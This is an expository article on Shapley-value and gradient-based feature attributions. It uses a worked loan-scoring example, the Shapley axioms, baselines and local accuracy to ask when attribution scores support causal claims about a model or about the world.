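# Shapley and gradient feature attributions as causal explanations

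## Predictions, feature attributions and two causal questions

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number, positive or negative, to express how much that input contributed. Shapley-value methods, of which the software package SHAP is the best known, calculate these numbers using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients calculate them from the slope of the model's output with respect to each input.

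People often interpret feature attribution scores as causal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, collects typical claims from published applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. According to the survey, no standard method supports any of these claims without strong extra assumptions. The first two claims are about the model's output, while the third is about what the model predicts, such as disease or credit.

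### Models and their explanations

A trained model is treated here as a function f that takes a list of features, such as a person's age, income and number of past loans, and returns a number. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) describes supervised learning as an algorithm searching a class of functions for the one whose predictions are closest, on average, to the recorded outcomes in a set of examples. The algorithm can use any feature that helps predict the outcome, whether or not that feature causes it.

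Many such functions are too complicated for anyone to follow by reading them. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes the usual remedy, which is to apply explanation tools to a model after training. This produces post-hoc explanations. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, and a local explanation covers one output for one input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions are post-hoc and local.

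Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. The average estimate over past applicants is 0.80, and one applicant gets 0.62. The loan officer's screen shows a bar for each feature, pointing left for a negative score and right for a positive one:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | 3 | −0.12 |
| Annual income | £24,000 | −0.10 |
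| Years in current job | 6 | +0.05 |
| Other open loans | 2 | −0.01 |

The bars add up to −0.18, which is exactly 0.62 minus 0.80. This property is called local accuracy. The average of 0.80 is the reference value, and a different reference would give different bars. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out that asking how far an input is "responsible" for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead.

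The applicant will probably take the top bar to mean that the missed payments caused a drop of 0.12. Whether that is right depends on what "caused" means.

### Observing and setting

One influential family of theories in philosophy and statistics holds that X causes Y if changing X, in the right way, would change Y. The standard illustration is a barometer. When air pressure falls, the needle drops and a storm often follows. Suppose storms follow on one day in ten overall, but on six in ten of the days when the needle is low. A low needle is then a good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger would leave the chance of a storm at one in ten, because it wouldn't change the air pressure.

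The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(storm | needle = low) is the probability of a storm when someone observes a low needle, here 0.6. P(storm | do(needle = low)) is the probability of a storm when someone sets the needle low from outside, here 0.1. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention. It cuts the variable off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

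The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that not every deliberate act counts as an intervention. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and moves the barometer needle to match will find that the needle's position is still correlated with storms. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug may see them recover because the act of treatment has a placebo effect, even though the drug itself does nothing. An intervention on X to test whether X causes Y must therefore be independent of the other causes of Y and must affect Y, if at all, only through X.

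The size of a causal effect is then the value Y would take under do(X = x) minus the value it would take under do(X = x′), with the background circumstances held fixed. Like an attribution, it is measured against a point of comparison.

### Causal graphs and what they warn about

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another represents a possible direct causal influence. Dyer (2025) explains in *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* that two variables can be statistically associated when an open path connects them, whichever way its arrows point, but only a path whose arrows all point in the same direction along it represents causal influence.

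A confounder is a common cause of two variables, as air pressure is of a barometer's reading and a storm. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated a company's subscribers and trained a model to predict who would renew. The SHAP scores showed that customers who reported more bugs had higher predicted renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely. The confounder is the customer's need for the product, since customers who need it more also use it more, report more bugs and renew more often.

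A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. In an example by Loftus and colleagues, parental income affects school funding, which affects graduates' starting salaries, so funding mediates part of income's influence. An analyst who holds funding fixed removes that part and sees only income's direct effect.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Unlike a confounder, it creates an association between them only when someone holds it fixed or selects on it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of two unrelated diseases, either of which can put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients, those with one disease are less likely to have the other, because the first already accounts for their admission.

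Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a collider can affect an attribution. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. Their simplified formula adds 40 to the reading for diabetes and 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate, so a fasting diabetic and a healthy person who has eaten 100 units will both tend to show 125. Among people with the same high reading, a large breakfast is therefore evidence against diabetes. As a result, their Shapley values for high carbohydrate intake are negative, although breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the simulated population.

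An analyst can use the back-door condition to choose which variables to adjust for when estimating the effect of X on Y from observations alone. The chosen variables must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X, and none of them may be an effect of X. Dyer recounts a study of older adults in which abnormal heart tracings were associated with disability. The association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for about ten variables they had chosen using a graph, including age, obesity and heart disease. Some of the association remained when an automatic procedure chose the variables by statistical fit instead.

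Data of this kind do not determine the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two systems of equations that imply the same correlations among three measured variables. Intervening on the second variable would change the third under one system but not under the other. A model trained only to reproduce the correlations would fit both systems equally well.

### The model and the world

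Hospital records make it possible to separate the two causal questions. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals and asked how well laboratory tests predict survival three years later. For 233 of 272 common tests, the presence of an order, regardless of the result, was associated with different odds of survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of those, the odds of death were higher. The time of the test also predicted survival. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 91.4% for patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and Agniel and colleagues note that the hour of the test does not itself affect health.

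A model can use such a signal to improve its predictions. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) built two versions of a system that warns of intensive-care transfer, cardiac arrest or death among patients on general wards. One version used five vital signs and age, and the other added a yes-or-no input for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, without the results. With the extra input, the chance that the model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not rose from 0.831 to 0.849. The gain is modest, but it would be hard to explain if the output did not depend on the extra input.

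Suppose that an attribution method gives "tests ordered" a large positive score for one patient. On the model-level reading, the score means that this entry in the record affected the model's output. We can check this quickly by changing the entry from yes to no, leaving the vital signs the same, and running the model again. On the world-level reading, the score means that ordering the tests affected whether the patient deteriorated. To check that, doctors would have to order or withhold tests regardless of how ill patients looked, then compare the outcomes.

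The model-level claim is very likely true in this case. The world-level claim, that the order helped to make the patient ill, is false. The condition that worried the doctor caused both the order and the deterioration. Ordering a test probably helps the patient if it has any effect, since the result can prompt treatment. A hospital that acted on the world-level claim would order fewer tests in an attempt to save lives.

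Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for the true feature of an object and the value entered into the algorithm. The two are easy to confuse because they are ordinarily the same. An intervention can make them differ, as when a clerk types "no" into the field for a patient whose tests are already at the laboratory.

A score can also be wrong about the model but right about the outcome it predicts. For example, a lung cancer model's output could depend only on recorded tar stains on the fingers, in a population where every smoker has stains and nobody else does. A positive score for smoking would be wrong about the model, since changing the smoking entry doesn't change the output, but right about lung cancer, which smoking does cause. Janzing and colleagues show that one variant of the Shapley method makes this error with a function that copies one input and does not depend on the other,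 giving the unused input a non-zero score.

Sometimes a feature matters on both readings but in opposite directions. In a salary simulation by Loftus and colleagues, higher parental income directly lowers salary when school funding is held fixed, but the predictions of a model trained on the same data rise with parental income. The two readings can also agree, as in a simulation of subscribers by Dillon and colleagues. The SHAP scores for the state of the regional economy closely followed its true effect on renewal, because in that simulation the economy varies independently of everything else that matters.

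The world-level reading worries most writers on medicine. CHAI describes a case in which a system flags a patient for sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor, and a clinician is tempted to take this as an explanation of the disease. The model-level reading is also disputed. CHAI advises against any causal interpretation of SHAP and reserves the word "causal" for tools that search for parts of an input sufficient to produce the model's classification. Janzing and colleagues, by contrast, treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and defend one version of the Shapley method on that ground.

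### A minimal demand, and the evidence that bears on it

Settling such disputes requires a standard for what counts as a causal explanation. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) adopt the philosopher James Woodward's view that to explain something is to answer questions about what would have been different. X helps to explain Y if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y. This accounts for why explanation is asymmetric while correlation is not. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way around.

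A causal explanation should therefore at least support a true claim about what would differ if someone set the feature to another value. This requirement is deliberately weak. The output need not change by exactly the attribution score, and the explanation need not describe the mechanism, although richer theories of explanation require that. The requirement still rules out explaining a storm by the barometer needle, since moving the needle would not change the storm.

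For the loan, this demand can be read in two ways. At the model level, the bar for missed payments should support a claim such as "if the bank had entered zero missed payments and left the rest of the form unchanged, the estimate would have been higher than 0.62." At the world level, it should support the claim that if the applicant had paid on time last year, they would be more likely to repay this loan. This second claim may well be false if an unsteady income caused both the missed payments and the present risk, and rerunning the bank's model cannot show whether it did.

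Whether feature attributions can serve as causal explanations is partly a mathematical question. The methods have exact definitions, so it is possible to derive what a score implies about any model that meets the stated conditions, and to prove that some facts about a model can't be recovered from its scores. These proofs don't give the size of the errors in the models people actually build, so researchers have to measure it by intervening and comparing the effects with the scores.

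*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports one such comparison for a neural network's internal features rather than its inputs. In one part of the experiment, the scores of three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly with the effects of intervening on the features. The result covers only one model and one task, but it is a reason not to substitute agreement between methods for an intervention.

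Claims about the world need evidence from outside the model, either from trials or from domain knowledge that can justify a causal graph. Studies of users address a separate question, how people interpret the scores, since a score that is accurate about the model can still mislead a clinician who takes it to be about the patient. How much an explanation should provide beyond the minimal demand is a philosophical question that experiments on a model cannot settle.

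## What Shapley and gradient attributions compute, and what local accuracy guarantees

Shapley and gradient attributions both divide the difference between a prediction and a reference output among the model's features. Shapley methods switch features from their reference values to their actual values and record how the output changes. Gradient methods multiply the output's slope with respect to each feature by that feature's distance from its reference value. A loan model small enough to work out by hand can illustrate both.

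The model uses two yes-or-no features. Let a be 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the applicant has savings. The score is

f(a, b) = 10 + 20a + 10b + 40ab

An applicant with neither a job nor savings scores 10. A job alone adds 20 points, and savings alone add 10. An interaction term adds another 40 points only when an applicant has both. The applicant in question has both and scores 80, so if the baseline is an applicant with neither, the attributions have to divide 70 points. Of these, 20 clearly belong to the job and 10 to the savings, but the other 40 disappear if either is taken away.

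### Averaging over orders

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the game-theory rule behind Shapley attributions in 1953. It needs a value function v, which gives the joint payoff of every possible coalition, or subset of the players. In an attribution, the features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest are missing. If "missing" means "set to the baseline", the loan model has these coalition values:

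| Features present | Model input | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 10 |
| Job | (1, 0) | 30 |
| Savings | (0, 1) | 20 |
| Job and savings | (1, 1) | 80 |

The Shapley calculation starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time, and credits each with the change it makes. If the job is added first, it gets 30 − 10 = 20 points and the savings get 80 − 30 = 50. If the savings are added first, they get 10 and the job gets 60. Each feature's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is 40 for the job and 30 for the savings. These sum to 70.

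With d features there are d! possible orders. Many of them have the same features arriving before feature i, and grouping those together gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i, the change in output when i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always 1/2. With three, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one feature, and 1/3 when S has two.

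The Shapley shares sum to the difference between v with all features and v with none. If features are added one at a time, in any order, the changes in v sum to this difference because the intermediate values cancel. Each feature's share is its average change across all orders, so the shares have the same sum. This holds for any model and any value function, even a badly chosen one.

The 40 points attributed to the job are an average of two effects. Gaining a job adds 20 points for an applicant without savings and 60 points for an applicant with savings, so no applicant gains 40 points from it.

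### The four axioms

Shapley defended the rule by proving that it is the only one with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the shares sum to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one. This is local accuracy under its older name.
- **Symmetry:** two players who make the same contribution to every coalition get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
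- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the other two.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* outlines the proof of uniqueness, which the loan model can illustrate. The 70 points split into three games. The first awards 20 points whenever the job is present, the second awards 10 whenever the savings are present, and the third awards 40 only when both are. Savings are a dummy in the first game, so the job gets all 20. Likewise, the savings get all 10 in the second. The two features are interchangeable in the third game, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 20. Additivity then gives 20 + 20 = 40 for the job and 10 + 20 = 30 for the savings. Every value function splits into games of this kind in exactly one way, so the axioms determine the shares uniquely.

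The 40 points are divided equally only because of the symmetry axiom. Running the model on more applicants would not show that 20 of the points belong to the job, since all 40 vanish when either feature is missing. Symmetry is a fairness principle, reasonable for sharing a bill, rather than a finding about the model.

### SHAP

Several groups had applied Shapley's rule to predictions before Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Their idea was to treat an explanation as a small model in its own right:

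g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Here each z is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it is missing, and φ₀ is the reference value. The explanation of the loan score is g = 10 + 40z₁ + 30z₂. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods produce explanations of this form and proposed three properties that a good explanation should have.

Local accuracy requires g to equal the model's output when all the features of the explained input are present. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from that input. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in a new model as in the old one, its score must not go down. For example, if the bank raises the interaction term from 40 to 60, the job is still worth 20 points without savings but is now worth 80 with them, and its Shapley value rises from 40 to 50. *Consistent Individualized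 Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) shows that the Saabas method, an earlier method for decision trees, has local accuracy and missingness but violates consistency, because it can lower a feature's score when the model comes to depend on that feature more.

Lundberg and Lee mistakenly stated that only Shapley values have all three properties, and that symmetry need not be assumed because it follows from consistency. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample that adds the features in one fixed order instead of averaging over orders. With the job always first, the loan scores are 20 and 50, which sum to 70. They are consistent because each is a single marginal contribution. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proves the point in general, using a case in which two features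 are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. The features are interchangeable, yet a fixed order gives them 2 and 1. Van Batenburg also proves that Shapley values are the only solution once a suitable symmetry condition is restored.

Even the corrected theorem applies only after someone chooses a value function. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output given the known features, and often simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. The theorem doesn't specify which distribution the missing features should be drawn from, and that choice is important for causal readings.

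Calculating exact Shapley values for d features takes 2^d coalition values, more than a million when d is 20. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects to find a fast algorithm that works for every model. One solution is to average each feature's contribution over a random sample of orders. Another is Kernel SHAP, which evaluates a sample of coalitions and fits g to the results by weighted linear regression, with weights that would produce the exact Shapley values if the sample contained every coalition. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) describes a common refinement that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that when features interact only in pairs, a paired method needs only one random order to get the exact answer. For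 decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly, although it usually gives different results from the sampling methods.

Kernel SHAP constrains its regression so that the scores sum to the correct total. The sum is therefore exact even when the sample is too small to estimate the individual scores well, so a correct sum is not evidence that the sampling was adequate.

### Gradients and saturation

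The gradient of a function is its list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Software can calculate all the slopes of a neural network in a single backward pass, so the gradient is among the attributions that need the least compute.

To find the gradient of the loan score, we let a and b take any value between 0 and 1. The slope with respect to a is 20 + 40b, and the slope with respect to b is 10 + 40a. At (1, 1) the gradient is (60, 50).

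A slope is measured per unit of the feature, so it isn't yet a contribution. In a linear model, analysts often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see how much that term adds. Gradient times input extends this to other models by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. Both features are 1 for this applicant, so the result is again (60, 50). These add up to 110, more than the applicant's whole score of 80, because the method credits each feature with the full 40 points of the interaction.

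Gradient times input also depends on the zero point of the measurement scale. If a model's output rises by 2 for each degree Celsius, a temperature of 20 °C gets a score of 40. In Fahrenheit the same temperature is 68 degrees and the slope is 1.11, so the score is about 76.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point to a more serious problem with slopes. Their example is the function

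f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1 however large x becomes. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of 0. Yet x is the only input, and resetting it to 0 would bring the output down from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. A bank's model would behave this way if savings raised the score up to some amount and made no difference beyond it.

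The slope of 0 correctly describes small changes, since moving x from 2 to 2.1 doesn't change the output. It becomes misleading when someone takes it to mean that the output doesn't depend on x.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to measure the slope all the way from the baseline to the input instead of only at the end. If x is the input and x′ is the baseline, the Integrated Gradients score of feature i is

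IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front of it is the feature's change from baseline to input.

For the loan score, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). The slope with respect to the job is 20 + 40α, which averages 40 over the line, and the slope with respect to savings is 10 + 40α, which averages 30. Each feature increases by 1, so the scores are (40, 30), the same as the Shapley values. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. Multiplying the average slope of 1/2 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

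The attributions from integrated gradients sum exactly to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, each feature contributes the output's slope in that feature times the speed at which the feature changes. These contributions add up to the output's rate of change, and integrating that rate along the line gives the total change in output.

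When the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, completeness means that feature receives the whole difference in output, because Integrated Gradients gives zero to every unchanged feature. Sundararajan and colleagues define a weaker property, sensitivity, which requires only that the feature get a non-zero score when the outputs differ. The plain gradient violates it under saturation. They also want implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Integrated Gradients satisfies this because gradients depend only on the function the network computes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer and can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Integrated Gradients also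 satisfies versions of Shapley's dummy, symmetry and additivity axioms.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total of the attributions within 5% of the true difference in output, and they recommend checking that total and adding points if it is off. Unlike in Kernel SHAP, this check tests the accuracy of the numerical approximation.

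Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that path methods, which accumulate slopes along a route from baseline to input, are the only methods that satisfy completeness, additivity, dummy and implementation invariance. They cited a theorem from the economics of cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. It assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as well as rise. Once negative scores are allowed, methods whose routes double back also satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues restore the claim by adding an axiom that rules out negative scores for functions that never decrease. The result still covers averages over several routes, including the Shapley value.

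### The same total, different shares

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on the loan score, as they do on any function in which each feature appears only to the first power. They differ on a small variation, f = ab². With input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), there is 1 point to divide.

For the function f(a, b) = ab², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output is 0 unless both features are present. A feature's marginal contribution is therefore 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from baseline to input, where a = b = α. The slope with respect to a is b² = α², and the slope with respect to b is 2ab = 2α², so the scores are (1/3, 2/3). Both methods are locally accurate, and both treat interchangeable features alike.

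Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference geometrically. With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a square. Each order of adding the features is a route along the edges, and the Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over these routes. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal instead. If we split each feature into many small steps and treat each step as a separate player, random routes across the resulting grid approach the diagonal as the steps shrink. For a smooth function, the Shapley calculation then converges to Integrated Gradients.

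The two methods therefore use different facts about the model. With a single baseline, Shapley values depend only on the function's values at the corners. The functions ab and ab² are equal there, so they have the same Shapley values, even though they respond differently to b in between. Integrated Gradients depends only on the function close to the diagonal, so it can miss what happens at the corners. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Along the diagonal x₁ is the smaller number, so it gets all the credit for the output of 1 and x₂ gets 0. But setting x₂ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0, so a zero from Integrated Gradients doesn't mean that removing the feature would leave the output unchanged. Shapley values give each number 1/2, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective"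 to prefer one result to the other.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for the same output, and it isn't always clear what justifies either set. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), with baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and Najmi calculate scores of 180 and 36 for Integrated Gradients and 170 and 46 for Shapley values. Both pairs add up to 216. They find the first pair "a bit more principled" because it divides the output in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. This argument relies on proportionality, which is another axiom and, like the others, can't be discovered by running the model.

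The two methods also feed different inputs to the model. When a photograph is compared with a black image, Integrated Gradients uses darker versions of the photograph, while Shapley methods use images that combine parts of the photograph with black patches. In the loan example, the Shapley calculation uses four possible applicants, while Integrated Gradients uses applicants with fractional values for having a steady job, which no real applicant could have.

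### How the baseline changes the scores

So far the comparison has been with an applicant who has neither a job nor savings. The scores of the same applicant, under the same model, look quite different against other baselines. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree in every row of this table:

| Baseline | Baseline output | Job | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
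| Job only | 30 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Savings only | 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Average over the four kinds of applicant | 35 | 25 | 20 | 45 |

The job gets 0 against the "job only" baseline because both applicants have one, so it cannot account for any difference between them. This score doesn't mean that the model ignores jobs. The last row averages the scores over four baselines, including the applicant's own profile, and assumes that all four kinds of applicant are equally common. Every row is locally accurate, but even the ranking depends on the baseline, with the job ahead of savings in three rows and behind in one.

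Many programs use a baseline of all zeros by default, but the meaning of zero can depend on an arbitrary choice in how the data were coded. Suppose the bank records "no savings" as 1 and "savings" as 0. The all-zero applicant now has savings and no job, and the scores for our applicant change from (40, 30) to (60, 0), although the model's behaviour has not changed. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes the same point with a linear model that includes height, weight and gender. Reversing the code for gender changes the attributions under a zero baseline but not under a baseline of average values.

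For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that every black pixel then gets a score of zero because it already equals the baseline, which is a problem if the network is recognising a blackbird. Researchers have tried averaging the results for a black and a white baseline, or using a sample of training images as baselines instead.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal. The second condition matters because tiny changes to a picture of a microscope can bring a network's score for "elephant" to zero, and if that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect those changes. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest matching the baseline to the purpose. For an applicant refused a loan, a baseline of the same age would give age a score of zero and attribute the whole difference in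 output to things the applicant can change. This is sensible advice, but a score of zero can then reflect the analyst's choice of baseline.

### What "locally accurate" means

Local accuracy means that the attributions plus a baseline value sum exactly to the model's output at one input. It guarantees nothing about nearby inputs, although the word "local" suggests that it does.

Local accuracy is one equation, so it cannot determine several scores. For the loan, (40, 30) is locally accurate, but so are (70, 0), (35, 35) and (1,000, −930), and the other axioms are needed to choose among them. The equation does give the scores a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness grounds the meaning of the scores' size and sign, and an attribution of 40 does mean 40 points of loan score, unlike a slope of 40.

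A feature's score is in points, but it need not equal the points lost when that feature is removed. The job's score is 40, yet the applicant would lose 60 points without the job and 50 without the savings. These losses add up to 110, so no pair of scores that sums to 70 could match both. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a family of stricter properties called Sensitivity-n, which require the scores of any n features to add up to the change in output when those n are removed together. Local accuracy requires this only when all the features are removed at once.

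A locally accurate score can also have the wrong sign for small changes. Take a model with one input, f(x) = 4x − x², at x = 3 with a baseline of 0. The output is 3, so any locally accurate method gives x a score of +3. The slope at that point is −2, so raising x slightly would lower the output. Both numbers are correct because the score measures the total change in output between x = 0 and x = 3, while the slope measures the rate of change at x = 3. Impossibility theorems show that this mismatch also occurs in much larger classes of models.

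In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ask that an explanation match how the model behaves near the input, which they call local fidelity. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, such as words deleted from a text or patches of an image greyed out. It runs the model on each copy and weights the results so that copies closer to the original count more. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results, usually with only a handful of features, and reports the coefficients as the explanation. The linear model's output at the input itself can differ from the original model's.

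With two yes-or-no features, there are only four possible copies. If the applicant's own profile gets a weight of 1, each profile with one feature switched off gets 1/3, and the profile with both off gets 1/9, then the best-fitting line, including a constant, is −12.5 + 50a + 40b. The table shows the predictions of this line, the Shapley explanation, 10 + 40a + 30b, and the straight-line extension of the gradient at (1, 1), −30 + 60a + 50b.

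| Applicant | Model | Shapley | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 80 | 80 | 77.5 | 80 |
| Job only | 30 | 50 | 37.5 | 30 |
| Savings only | 20 | 40 | 27.5 | 20 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | −12.5 | −30 |

The Shapley explanation is exact for the applicant and the baseline but 20 points too high for the two profiles in between. LIME is closer for those two profiles but misses the applicant's own score by 2.5 points. The gradient line is exact for the applicant and for anyone who differs from the applicant in one feature, but it misses the baseline by 40 points. The gradient therefore describes the model near the applicant but does not satisfy local accuracy. It is exact for the neighbouring profiles only because the loan score is linear in each feature separately. In the saturation example, it would predict no change from x = 2 down to x = 0.

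Losing the savings would lower the applicant's score by 50 points. The gradient gives 50, LIME gives 40 and the Shapley value gives 30. For someone with neither feature, getting a job would raise the score by 20 points, and the job's Shapley value of 40 is the closest of the three attributions.

Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of regression as LIME but weights the perturbed copies of the input differently. Lundberg and Lee's weights are infinite for the full coalition and the empty one, which forces the fitted linear model to match the original model's output in both cases. The remaining weights are symmetric. With ten features, a copy that keeps nine of them gets a weight of 0.1, and so does a copy that keeps only one. The weights therefore don't favor copies that are closer to the explained input.

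With LIME, someone has to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that the fitted model can degenerate when the neighbourhood is too small. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) objects that the fitted line may put the explained input in the wrong class. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a model can be too curved near an input for any short linear explanation to be faithful, but point out that LIME can show the user how well the line fits the altered copies. For the Shapley explanation of the loan score, the same check would reveal the two 20-point errors, which the exact sum of 70 does not reveal.

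## Mathematical conditions for a causal reading of the model

The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every subset of the features, but a model that expects ten numbers cannot run on four, so the missing features need values. These can come from a single baseline. Most Shapley software instead draws them from the data and averages the resulting outputs, and researchers disagree about which values to draw. The choice determines whether the scores describe what would happen if someone changed the model's inputs.

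### Two ways to fill in missing features

Suppose a lender's model uses age and years of work experience, and the applicant is 22. To work out the value of knowing only the age, an analyst fixes it at 22 and draws the experience from past records. Drawing from all past applicants gives marginal Shapley values, and some of the artificial records will then combine an age of 22 with 30 years of work. Drawing only from applicants aged 22 gives conditional Shapley values. If T is the set of fixed features, the two value functions are

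marginal: v(T) = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(T) = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) | X_T = x_T ]

Here E is an average over the data, lowercase x stands for the applicant's own values, and capital X stands for values that vary from record to record. The two functions agree when the features are statistically independent, but features rarely are.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. This is hard to estimate because few records match an applicant on several features at once, so they assumed the features were independent and used the marginal average as an approximation. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) aimed to estimate the conditional average more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argued that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal average, so better estimates of the conditional average would make the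 scores worse.

Practice is still split between marginal and conditional Shapley values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal values by default, and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports the same default for the most common packages. However, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as the standard.

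### From setting an input to the marginal average

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real properties from the values entered into the program, and treat the entered values as the causes of the output. This is hardly controversial, since the program computes the output only from its inputs.

The resulting causal graph has an arrow from each real property to its own input and from each input to the output. It has no arrows between inputs, because typing a new age into a form doesn't change the experience field. The real properties may affect one another in any way, or share causes.

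Now suppose someone sets the inputs in T to the values x_T. The intervention cuts the arrows into those inputs. The other inputs still copy their real properties, which have not changed, so they keep the joint distribution they had before:

P(X_rest | do(X_T = x_T)) = P(X_rest)

The output is f applied to whatever arrives, and averaging it over this distribution gives

E[ output | do(X_T = x_T) ] = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) ]

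The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The conditional value function instead gives the output to expect after learning that an applicant is 22. Unlike typing an age into the form, learning someone's age changes what we should expect about their experience.

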